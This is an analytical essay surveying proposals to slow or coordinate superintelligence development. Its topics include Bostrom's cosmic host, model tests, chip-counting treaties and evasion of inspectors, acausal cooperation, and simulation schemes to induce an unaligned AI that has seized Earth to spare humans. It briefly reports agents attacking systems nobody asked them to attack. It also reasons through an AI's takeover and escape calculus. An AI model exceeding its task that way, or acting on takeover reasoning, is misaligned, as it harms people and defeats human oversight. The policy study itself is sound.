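Bostrom's first reply is that we can already make some guesses. *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* suggests that we should avoid harming things the host probably cares about, cooperate where everyone gains, be modest and willing to learn, and secure resources that we later put under the control of cosmic norms. Most of this is good advice whether or not there is a host. The point about resources is more distinctive, but Bostrom puts a question mark after the suggestion that it means preventing extinction and building AI. His second reply is that cosmic cooperation is worth some investment even if it has only a small chance of working. That may justify small gestures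 of goodwill, but it doesn't settle whether to speed up or delay superintelligence.

Bostrom also replies that a superintelligence would be better than we are at discovering the norms. However, people have to decide when to build it before they can ask it. Even then, reasoning alone might not be enough, since the AI might need evidence from telescopes to learn whether anyone else exists.

The AI would also need a reason to comply with any norms it found. Bostrom expects it to follow them if this serves its interests, but if the reasons are purely moral, it will comply only if it already cares about morality. Some of the prudential reasons may also depend on ignorance, as they did for the two agents sharing the cake machine. Bostrom raises this possibility about a better-informed humanity, but it applies equally to a superintelligence.

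*ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* tests whether current AI models favour the host. It gave them 30 invented dilemmas and asked them to rank answers that put human welfare first, reduced suffering, or followed the host's presumed wishes. Nearly all the models ranked the host's answer last, with Google's Gemini a partial exception. Anthropic's models leaned towards human welfare and OpenAI's towards reducing suffering. When the prompt included principles that gave the host a 90 percent chance of existing, Gemini 3 Pro ranked the host's answer first 35 percent of the time, up from 18 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6's rate rose by only 3 points. Gemini 3 Pro showed a larger increase, of 25 points, when the prompt instead included principles for choosing policies, even though these principles never mentioned aliens or simulations.

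Most of these tests used only three runs, and the models were far from superintelligent, so the results are weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do. But they give no sign that AIs from different companies are converging on deference to a host.

Anyone who could pass off their own wishes as the host's might control an AI that did defer, and people would have no independent way to check whose wishes they were. Gemini called this danger the "False God Exploit" when the post's author had AI models discuss Bostrom's paper.

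## Can an agreement on Earth be checked and enforced?

Inspectors can count computer chips, whereas nobody can observe the norms of a cosmic host. People disagree about whether rivals on Earth can watch each other closely enough to know that the others are waiting, and punish cheating heavily enough to deter it.

### Who could break it

Few organisations can afford to train the most capable models, and most of them are in the United States or China. Those two governments could therefore restrain nearly all the leading developers. Chatham House, a British think tank, cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend $527 billion on capital projects in 2026. It also cites a projection by the head of OpenAI that one future training run could cost $100 billion.

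Others are close behind, however. Amodei writes that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If only the United States and China paused, it would probably take a couple of years for the next competitor to catch up. The two countries could start an agreement, but they would soon have to recruit or restrain everyone else.

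### A treaty built on counting chips

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction on its present course. They propose a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence for as long as it takes to make it safe, possibly decades. It would work as follows:

1. The United States and China set up a council to run the agreement and recruit other states. Each keeps its own means of checking on the other, because neither is likely to trust anyone else's word.
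2. Members locate existing AI chips through sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. They also track new chips as factories produce them.
3. Owners put their chips in monitored facilities. Outside these, nobody may keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.
4. Inspectors check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. The treaty bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free of both.
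5. Members ban research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or help people evade the inspectors. They enforce this ban through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower programmes.
6. Members refuse to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. They answer violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and may go on to disrupt a dangerous project directly.

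The limit is low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, four times what the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train another on that scale.

A rough calculation shows how the limits relate. Suppose an H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. Sixteen H100s would take about two weeks to perform 10²² calculations and four years to perform 10²⁴. A hidden cluster of 1,000, costing about $31 million at the same price per chip, would reach 10²⁴ in 23 days. Inspectors would therefore have to find clusters far smaller than today's giant data centres.

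Breaking the limit would not necessarily produce anything dangerous, and nobody knows how large a dangerous run would be. If a dangerous run took 10²⁶ calculations, the hidden cluster would need more than six years to finish it. Inspectors with a 10 percent chance of finding the cluster each month would almost certainly find it before then. Ten thousand chips could finish in under eight months and, at the same rate of detection, would have a 45 percent chance of escaping notice, but a site that large should be easier to find.

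Some experts think checks like these must wait for new technology, such as chips that can prove what they have been doing without revealing company secrets. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that they need not wait. It proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each leading developer, with broad access to the buildings and permission to read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. A large project would be much harder to hide from people in the building than from a satellite.

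The difficulty is getting states to let the inspectors in. Chatham House thinks China cannot accept outside access to confidential training processes or to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), while the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty. These are judgements about politics, which can change, but the low-technology approach requires inspectors to have that access.

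### What inspectors could miss

Counting chips works only while dangerous AI needs many of them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ calculations to train would take about 4 × 10²¹. The 16 chips that anyone may keep could then train it in six days instead of four years.

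Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much computing as two years of ordinary progress. Another such idea could make the limits obsolete with little warning, and a researcher can think of it without using a data centre.

This is why the treaty's most intrusive provision bans some research. Scher and colleagues expect the ban to be manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could also check the medium-sized training runs that the treaty permits for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had done banned research. But ideas leave less evidence than data centres, so enforcing the ban would depend heavily on people reporting their colleagues.

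Trained models are another problem because they can be copied, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than the thousands needed to train a leading model. Once a model exists that is dangerous to run, inspectors have to monitor how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. If the dangerous model's weights are public, there may be no way to recall it. A treaty would therefore be much easier to check if it were signed before such a model exists.

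### Slowing down until 2040

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit, prefers a slowdown to a long halt. Its members include Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the post on commitment races. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this course but does not predict it.

The plan begins with a temporary halt. Both countries declare their computing infrastructure, and the whole world stops training new models while they negotiate. Development then resumes under a deal with four principles, set out in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

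- The deal bans rapid bursts of progress driven by AI systems that automate AI research.
- Data centres that train leading models publish their designs, training methods and safety techniques. Those that serve customers can stay private.
- Several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, so that no project gains an overwhelming lead.
- Progress is reversible. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing capacity that the other has added since signing it.

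One argument against a permanent halt is that it would not last. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* says that a halt would probably fall apart within years or decades, perhaps restarting the race in worse political conditions. A longer halt also gives a secret project more time to succeed. If the chance that either the halt collapsed or a secret project succeeded were 2 percent each year, the total risk would be 18 percent after ten years and 45 percent after thirty.

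Scher and colleagues are more worried that ten years would be too short. A treaty that allows a long halt can end early if researchers solve the safety problems quickly, but a deadline can pass while those problems are still unsolved.

The two proposals also differ on openness. Under Plan A, outsiders could see "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo told Axios, and use this to check a company's safety work. But a secret project could also use the published training methods, and as these improved, it would need fewer chips. MIRI's treaty would suppress research on training methods for that reason. Plan A's openness is therefore safest if inspectors can find nearly all the chips.

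The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A is only half a deal, because it details how to make computer use visible to governments but has no procedures for making decisions. If one government thinks the next model is safe to train and the other does not, inspectors can establish that both are looking at the same model, but someone still has to decide whether to train it. MIRI's council could face the same deadlock, since it would begin with only two members.

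### Making cheating costly

Detection deters cheating only if a penalty follows. Suppose a secret project is worth *G* to a state if it succeeds, and the state loses *L* if others catch it in time. Cheating is worthwhile when the chance of being caught is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *G* equals *L*, a 50 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If *G* is ten times *L*, inspectors need to catch 91 percent of cheats. Economic sanctions may therefore be too weak against a state that expects superintelligence to make it dominant, though they could work against one that doubts this or fears losing control of the system.

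The threat of sabotage is a harsher deterrent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, considers a world where countries hold back because each expects its rivals to attack any project that gets too far ahead. This requires no treaty, but security must be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model and weak enough for other states to watch the project and break into it. The better companies protect their models, the less rivals can see of what they are doing. Attacks could also escalate into war.

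Plan A would use kill switches to make deterrence more orderly. Each government would control switches on the other's new computing capacity, so neither could stockpile chips under the deal and then use them to win a race. But a state that planned to cheat might secretly disable the switches on its own chips before triggering those on its rival's. Unless inspectors could rule this out, the switches would give each side a reason to act first in a crisis, as vulnerable nuclear weapons do.

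A treaty can also be too easy to abandon. If the chips still exist, a state that openly withdraws can start a large training run soon afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the chips and the chip factories would lengthen this delay to perhaps a decade. They chose to keep both so that people could go on using existing AI, and they rely on other states to respond quickly to a withdrawal.

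### A broker for rival laboratories

Treaties and penalties need governments willing to use or threaten force. Kapelko's "Pigouvian matchmaker" is meant to work without force. It is named after taxes that charge people for the harm they cause others. It starts from Tan's model, in which states or companies race even though each expects a loss, and adds a broker that arranges voluntary deals between laboratories.

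In these deals, two laboratories might share computing power, data or non-competing discoveries, but they would not promise to slow down. Kapelko expects such deals to be rare without help, even though there are few laboratories and they already know each other. The laboratories would have to find assets that complement each other, agree on who owns the results, write a contract without revealing secrets, and build their own system for checking compliance.

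If a deal would bring two laboratories 20 in total but cost them 25 to arrange themselves, they won't make it. If a broker can arrange it for a fee of 8, each ends up 6 better off. Kapelko assumes, but does not demonstrate, that the costs of arranging a deal exceed the gain. The paper's formal condition requires only that they exceed some fraction of the gain, but a deal that costs less than it brings in is still worth making.

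These deals would normally make the race more dangerous by helping both laboratories reach a dangerous system sooner. The fee is supposed to equal the expected harm from this acceleration, and the broker spends it on safety research. If enough money comes in and the research works, the chance of a safe system eventually rises enough to eliminate Tan's "suicide region".

The laboratories might use the broker once and then deal directly to avoid the fee. Kapelko proposes excluding any that do. In the example, each laboratory saves 4 now by going around the broker but loses 6 in every later round, assuming one deal per round and certain detection. The threat works if the laboratories weight the next round at least 40 percent as much as the present one. As in other repeated games, the threat weakens if they think the race is about to end.

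A more basic difficulty is that the right fee rises with the size of the possible disaster. If a deal raises the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points, and the disaster would do 200 in damage, the right fee is 10 and both laboratories still gain. If the damage is 1,000, the fee is 50 and nobody will pay it. Blocking such a deal is the right result, but the broker then has no money for safety research, and the laboratories keep racing separately.

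Another weakness, which Kapelko identifies, is that some research meant to make AI safer also makes it more capable. If too much of the money ends up advancing capability, extra deals speed up the race, and expanding the broker does not help. The mechanism is therefore better suited to funding safety research than to stopping anyone from racing.

### What developers did in 2026

Events in 2026 offer some evidence about how far restraint can go without any of these arrangements. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors. He also pointed to an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with access like an employee's, coordination among companies in democracies,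 and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did, and has since begun working with such evaluators.

It then delayed training a new model in November. Amodei attributed the delay to higher standards for security and alignment, not to any incident. A reader of StanislavKrym's post about the delay wrote that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much in the autumn.

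So a company will sometimes hold back on its own, even in a close race. But Anthropic's delay was short, and outsiders could do little to check it. Another reader of the post wondered whether the company had simply finished one stage of training and would use its computers for the next. A third replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. Resident evaluators could settle such questions, so Anthropic's first step is more useful to a future agreement than the delay itself.

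The delay will probably postpone dangerous capabilities only slightly, because research continues during it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates a median of 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei wants a law that sets this period at 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that waiting has a limited effect because researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, with independent auditors checking that they comply.

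| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days, to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days, to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days, to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 percent cap on computing for capability research | About a year, to very rapid AI-driven progress | Larsen and Dean |

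These figures differ widely, but they are not independent. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and Larsen and Dean published their estimate through the same organisation. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and only the cap comes close to providing that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day promise to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

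On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it is voluntary and not legally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Auditors could later help to verify a slowdown, but the accord does not require companies to slow down.

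Going further may be illegal, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX both responded favourably to his essay, but without government support they may not be free to act on it together.

Karpf also doubts that the industry should regulate itself, pointing out that Anthropic is winning the race that its head wants to slow. OpenAI similarly argues, in *a blueprint for a federal framework*, that the pace of AI should not be left to any one laboratory. A law could bind every American developer at once and remove the fear of losing to a domestic rival. Amodei's second essay proposes a law that would require the waiting period, risk assessments, testing and resident evaluators, and would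 let the government block dangerous training runs. Binding limits on pace are still only proposals, so events in 2026 cannot show whether they would hold.

### Washington, Beijing and the missile precedent

An American law would leave China free to continue. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so some deal with China is probably necessary. He would have the United States pause first, to gain time and show that it is serious, and resume if China seemed determined to race anyway. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that American restraint could slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on.

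The American and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps in September, during a Chinese state visit, to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can keep an accident from turning into a crisis, but it doesn't limit research or allow inspections of it. IFP, an American think tank, wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification methods before either side agrees to slow down. That seems sensible if the methods take longer to develop than the political will. Chatham House expects a lasting system to emerge only after a crisis, but there might be no time to develop one then.

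Rivals have checked each other's weapons before. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, it offered agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. In the main agreement, signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991. Each side watched the other destroy its missiles and stationed inspectors at one of the other's missile factories.

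This shows that hostile powers can accept intrusive inspections when both want the result, and suggests that they don't need to trust each other first. But a missile is a single object with one purpose, and once destroyed it is gone. AI chips also serve hospitals and banks, and anyone who has a model's weights can copy them.

A violation could also matter more with AI than with nuclear weapons. Both superpowers kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would not have let either defeat the other. A single hidden AI project might let one side defeat the other if the first superintelligence can dominate its rivals. Nuclear negotiators also had more time. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that the START treaty, which cut long-range nuclear weapons, took nine years of intermittent talks.

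The missile agreement eventually failed. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating it in 2014, Russia denied this, and the United States withdrew in 2019. The dispute could go on for five years because the new missiles did not give either side a decisive advantage in that time. If a secret project needed only eight months to finish a dangerous training run, other states would have to detect it, agree on what they had found and stop it within that time.

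## Do the choices of distant civilisations move together?

We can't inspect a civilisation beyond our cosmic horizon, so evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) relies on each side's choice being evidence about the other's. Supporters and critics mostly accept that an exact copy of you would choose as you do. They disagree about whether your choice is also evidence about the choices of agents who want different things, who are the only agents worth trading with.

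### What makes a choice evidence

Two agents can have a lot in common without either's choice being evidence about the other's. In a standard puzzle, Susan is deciding whether to smoke. Smoking is harmless in her world, but a hidden condition causes both lung cancer and a tendency to smoke, so smokers get cancer more often. An evidential reasoner should seemingly not smoke, even though abstaining would not prevent cancer. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, the companion piece to Chi and Aldred's introduction, gives the usual answer. The condition leads to smoking by making Susan want to smoke, and she can already tell whether she wants to, so her choice gives her no further evidence about her health.

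The same may be true of civilisations. Suppose that species with a certain kind of history tend to be cooperative, and that humans know they have that history. Humans can then already infer that similar species tend to cooperate, so one more cooperative act gives them no further evidence. A copy of you is different because its choice comes from the same reasoning as yours, and you don't know where that reasoning leads until you finish it. ECL therefore needs agents who deliberate as we do, not just agents with a similar temperament.

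Adopting ECL can make you less like the agents you hope to cooperate with. A commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* imagines that you resemble another agent in every way except that you practise ECL and it doesn't. You decide to cooperate because of a step in your reasoning that the other agent never takes, so your decision may be weak evidence of what it will do.

Knowledge can also break the link between choices. If a distant superintelligence already knew everything that people on Earth do, it would regard their choices as fixed, and its own choice would be no evidence about them. The evidence may therefore run in only one direction. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Charlie's, and Charlie's about Alice's, but never the reverse. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* concludes that Alice should help Charlie, the agent whose choice is evidence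 about her own. If everyone follows the same rule, Bob helps Alice, and Alice's decision to help Charlie is evidence that Bob will help her.

### Correlated with whom?

DiGiovanni argues that agents are probably much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, ECL gives humans and early AIs little reason to change what they do, and DiGiovanni thinks the same is probably true of advanced superintelligences.

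An earlier comment by DiGiovanni reaches this conclusion through functional decision theory, a relative of evidential reasoning in which you choose as if you were deciding for every agent that runs the same decision procedure. Following the ideal version would take more computation than any real agent has, so real agents have to estimate the value of each option by shortcuts and sort what they perceive into their own concepts. Two agents are very unlikely to use exactly the same shortcuts and concepts unless they are exact copies, and exact copies have the same values, so they have nothing to trade.

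This would settle the question if only exact copies counted. Many people who favour functional decision theory want it to cover near-copies too, but DiGiovanni has not found a version that does so without circular reasoning. Evidential reasoners can handle near-copies more easily because evidence comes in degrees. They need to know how quickly the correlation weakens as agents become less alike, and whether it weakens faster for agents whose values differ from their own.

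Jim Buhler's *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* gives a reason to expect agents whose decisions are linked to have similar values. Such agents need compatible decision theories, similar ways of processing evidence, and compatible evidence. Buhler thinks the most likely source of all this is a shared origin, which would also give them similar values. Similarly, animals that look and behave alike usually have a common ancestor, and only occasionally have they evolved the same features separately.

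Buhler also thinks these links are fragile. A person may react differently to the same argument depending on mood or on who presents it. Suppose Alice, who has just eaten lunch, plays a prisoner's dilemma against herself as she was before lunch, and another against a random alien who also accepts ECL. Buhler would bet on the two Alices' choices being linked, but even that link could fail.

A simple model shows how much a shared origin could matter. Suppose two agents' decisions are linked only if they settle 20 independent either-or questions of method in the same way. Unrelated agents do so by chance about once in a million cases. Agents with a common origin might automatically agree on 15 of the questions and match on the other five by chance once in 32 cases. Each of them would then be about 33,000 times as likely as an unrelated agent to be linked to you. In the earlier formula, if an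 act of help is worth a tenth of what the helper gives up, ECL is then worthwhile only when agents with other values outnumber those with yours by about 330,000 to one. The real ratio could be far higher or lower.

### Replies to the critics

*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* accepts that decision-makers may fall into separate clusters, with choices linked only within each cluster. But it suggests that the agents in our cluster might still hold roughly the same range of values as a much larger group, such as all evolved civilisations and their digital descendants. We could then help the agents in our cluster by helping that larger group.

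Buhler rejects this because whatever narrow path led an alien to reason as we do would also have shaped its values. Someone who guesses at those values may spend resources on agents who give nothing in return, and simulating the aliens to find out could use more resources than the trade would return. These doubts are reasonable, although Buhler says the essay states them more strongly than its author held them. The examples of mood and lunch also apply more to people than to superintelligences, which may reason much more steadily.

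A further difficulty is that different agents have different options. Suppose you can send a distant agent any sum you like, and it can either keep a dollar or give it up so that you receive ten. It is unclear which sum corresponds to its giving up the dollar. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* mentions unpublished work according to which this problem is serious enough to make ECL irrelevant, but takes the view that it only reduces ECL's value.

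The broad commitment described earlier is meant to avoid this problem. Finnveden makes a similar suggestion in *Asymmetric ECL*. Almost any agent could resolve to avoid doing great harm to other value systems, whatever it is able to build or destroy. This makes it easier to identify which choice by a distant agent would correspond to ours, but it doesn't show that distant agents will make that choice when we do.

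Someone who doubts evidential reasoning might still cooperate as a bet, which the philosopher William MacAskill and colleagues call the evidentialist's wager. If the causal view is right, cooperating wastes a little, but if the evidential view is right, many other agents' choices are at stake. Suppose cooperating uses 1 unit of resources and returns 100 if the evidential view is right. Cooperating is then worthwhile for anyone who gives that view more than a 1 percent chance. But the wager assumes that the evidential view favours cooperating. If your choice is linked mainly to those of agents who share your values, cooperating is evidence that they are all giving up resources too, and the high stakes become a reason to refuse.

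Supporters think the benefits are substantial but not overwhelming. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* reports Oesterheld's estimate that acting on ECL is worth about as much to him as multiplying his own resources, and those of correlated agents who share his values, by 1.5 to 5. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where researchers did some of the early work on ECL, says in its *Overview* that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

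### Estimates that nothing can correct

Estimates of how strong the correlations are depend partly on the methods of whoever makes them, and experience may never show which estimate is right. The dispute so far has instead treated the strength of the correlations as a fact for everyone to discover.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why. Let *y* be the chance that the other player waits if you wait, and *z* the chance that it waits if you hurry. Waiting is worth 1 + 2*y* and hurrying is worth 2 + 2*z*, so an evidential reasoner waits when *y* − *z* is above one half. Suppose two AIs agree that *z* is 0.2, but one puts *y* at 0.9 and the other at 0.5. The first AI waits and the second hurries. However many games the second AI plays, it learns only how others behave when it hurries. If they wait a fifth of the time, what it sees will match its estimate of *z*, and it will never find out what would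 have happened if it had waited.

There may be no right answer to how closely the choices of two AIs are linked. An AI is a program, and if it outputs "hurry", it could never have output "wait". Asking what a similar program would have done if the first had output "wait" is a bit like asking which theorems would be true if the second digit of pi were 9. An AI has to guess, using rules of thumb that worked well on questions that do have answers. Two superintelligences could therefore agree on all of physics and mathematics and still disagree about how closely their choices are linked.

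Talking might not settle the question either. If one AI says "I will cooperate if you do", the other still has to judge how well that statement predicts the speaker's behaviour. Civilisations that can never meet can't even exchange such statements.

The disagreement may shrink as agents become more capable. They constantly test their rules of thumb on real problems, such as predicting what a program will do, and perhaps only a few sets of rules perform very well on them. If all superintelligences end up with nearly the same set, they will make nearly the same guesses about untested cases. Agents in contact could also pool their rules, run them on problems with known answers, and trust whichever did best. An agent could also learn by occasionally trying the option it favours less, but only if it can observe the result, and a random defection could end cooperation that was going well.

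DiGiovanni doubts that superintelligences will all adopt the same decision procedure, partly because well-informed people still disagree about the basic thought experiments. Training may not make them converge either. It can reward an AI for keeping commitments that others see and respond to, but that doesn't mean the AI will act as if it had made commitments when nobody could have seen them, as is the case between civilisations that never meet.

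### Language models and their copies

Researchers can test these ideas on a small scale with today's language models. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) studies games where the players' interests partly conflict and no player can communicate with or affect the others.

Some recent models bring up superrationality and acausal decision theories when they reason about such games. According to Chan, this seems to help them avoid defecting against identical copies of themselves. Chan argues that another researcher's experiments, whose main example was OpenAI's GPT-5, show a disposition to cooperate with similar reasoners. Chan also argues that cooperation between different models requires further abilities, possibly quite advanced ones. A model that merely expects others to reason as it does can end up cooperating with one that exploits it, and Chan sees some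 evidence that GPT-5 is vulnerable to this.

The difference matters even in a simple case. Suppose a model meets a copy of itself with probability *h*, and otherwise meets a rival that foresees its move and always hurries. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma.

| The model's policy | Average payoff | If *h* is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 1 + 2*h* | 1.6 |
| Always hurry | 2 | 2.0 |
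| Wait only for copies | 2 + *h* | 2.3 |

A model willing to cooperate but unable to tell who it is facing does worse here than one that never cooperates. A civilisation has the same problem if it cannot tell which distant agents reason as it does.

GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may predict each other better. But in the 2026 tests on Bostrom's cosmic host described earlier, models from different companies still favoured different answers. Even close agreement between them would be little evidence about aliens, because the models all learned from human writing, which makes them relatives in Buhler's sense.

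### Insurance against losing control

One proposal draws on many of these ideas. Before a civilisation knows whether it will manage to align its AI, it could resolve to insure others like it against failure. If it succeeds, it will reward unaligned AIs elsewhere, meaning AIs that don't share their makers' goals, for leaving their makers alive. If it fails, it can hope that a more successful civilisation will reward the failed civilisation's AI for sparing its makers.

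Suppose a share *p* of civilisations succeed. Each of these ends up with *R* planets and spends a fraction *f* of them on such payments. If they divide the money evenly among the failed worlds, each unaligned AI can expect

*pfR*/(1 − *p*)

planets. Sparing its makers costs it roughly one planet, so the deal is attractive if *f* is above (1 − *p*)/(*pR*). At the low end of Hanson and colleagues' estimates, a civilisation ends up with 100,000 galaxies. With 100 billion planets in each, *R* is 10¹⁶.

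| Share that succeed | Least that each must pay, in planets | As a share of its planets |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| 20% | 4 | 4 in 10¹⁶ |
| 1% | 99 | About 1 in 10¹⁴ |
| 1 in a million | About 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁰ |
| 1 in 2⁷⁵ | About 4 × 10²² | 4 million times what it owns |

Each successful civilisation would need to hand over only a tiny share of what it owned, unless success is extraordinarily rare. An AI that spared people might lose much more than one planet, for example if it had to leave them the Sun. But even if it lost the equivalent of a thousand planets and only 1 percent of civilisations succeeded, the share would be only about one part in 10¹¹.

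The policy also looks worthwhile in advance. At the lowest rate, a civilisation has a chance *p* of having to give up (1 − *p*)/*p* planets, so its expected loss is 1 − *p* planets. In return, it has a chance 1 − *p* of needing the insurance and keeping its home. Whatever *p* is, it should take the insurance if it values its own inhabited planet more than one spare planet elsewhere.

Trade with unaligned AIs can't secure much more than survival for the civilisations that built them. If a fifth of civilisations succeed and give away everything they own, each unaligned AI gets only a quarter of what one civilisation controls, which is too little to persuade it to hand over half of what it controls.

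### Ten planets for one

A successful civilisation may have no way to deliver planets to an AI it can never reach. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes to solve this with simulations, an idea discussed in various forms since at least 2007. The civilisation would run many simulations of societies about to lose control of their first powerful AI, realistic enough to fool that AI. An AI that spares the simulated humans would receive ten planets in the real universe, while one that harms them could expect at best a server to run on.

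A young AI that has just taken over Earth would not know whether it was in the real world or a simulation. To earn the reward, it would have to alter its own code, before it became clever enough to find out, so that it could never harm the people on Earth. If it was in the real world, it would give up one planet and could still take the rest of the universe.

Let σ be the chance the AI assigns to being in a simulation. By sparing people, it gains 10σ planets on average and loses 1 − σ, so it should spare them if σ is above 1 in 11, even if it thinks a simulation is unlikely. If a fifth of civilisations succeed and each runs one simulation of a failed world, there is one simulated takeover for every four real ones, which puts σ at 20 percent. The AI then expects to gain 2 planets and lose 0.8 by sparing people.

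Matolcsi would offer more to an AI that cares only about its own survival. In the simulation, it would certainly survive if it handed power to a successor aligned with humanity. It would have a 50 percent chance if it kept power but spared people, and at most a 25 percent chance if it did neither. If keeping power would guarantee its survival in the real world and σ is 20 percent, it should hand over power when it is more than 87.5 percent sure that a real successor would protect it.

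### Whether enough civilisations succeed

Matolcsi quotes and answers objections from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had argued that decision theory will not save humanity from an unaligned AI. The most important objection, which concerns *p*, is that someone who gives humanity a 20 percent chance should not conclude that 20 percent of the possible futures branching off from today turn out well, because the outcome may already be settled in nearly all of them. If survival would take 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, the survivors could hardly buy a single star for the losers with everything they had. The last row of the table shows the same problem with a smaller *R*.

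Matolcsi doesn't believe the chance is anywhere near that low. He also sees no need to count only futures that branch off from today. Histories that split from ours 200 years ago could be counted too, and they would differ more in how competently people handled AI.

However, all these civilisations face much the same technical problem, so they may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that alignment is easy enough for nearly all of them to solve and an 80 percent chance that it is too hard for nearly all of them. In the hard case, hardly any civilisation is left to honour the deal. An AI that can't tell which case it is in, or whether it is simulated, might still accept the deal, because on average there is still one simulated takeover for every four real ones. An AI that could work out that alignment is hard would conclude that it was almost certainly in the real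 world, and would refuse. The insurance therefore depends on the AI knowing little about its makers' odds when it decides.

Soares also objects that the survivors would have to guess what an unknown AI wants, which might be paperclips or giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi replies that this doesn't matter if they offer planets, which the AI can use as it likes. The simulated AI also doesn't have to be a copy of the real one, as long as neither can tell which it is. This reply depends on the simulations being convincing. If a real AI noticed details about itself that no distant simulator was likely to invent, it could infer that it was real.

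### Whether the winners would pay

A civilisation has to keep its side of the deal only after it has succeeded, when its own planet is already safe. An updateless civilisation would do so anyway, as in counterfactual mugging, but an ordinary one might see no reason to.

Soares expects the survivors to have better uses for their planets. Matolcsi concedes that someone who cares only about the total amount of good in the universe should refuse, since that would mean giving up several flourishing planets to save one. But many people would gladly give up a few planets to save billions of lives elsewhere, and so few are needed that a small group could provide them all. Matolcsi promises to do so himself if he lives to see such a future, and published the proposal partly so that an AI might read it and take the offer seriously.

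Civilisations with this motive don't need to believe in ECL. They want to rescue the people in failed worlds and expect nothing back, so it doesn't matter to them whether other civilisations' choices follow theirs. The scheme still requires unaligned AIs to guess correctly that such civilisations exist. But it doesn't require the choices of civilisations with different values to be correlated, so DiGiovanni's and Buhler's doubts do little to weaken it.

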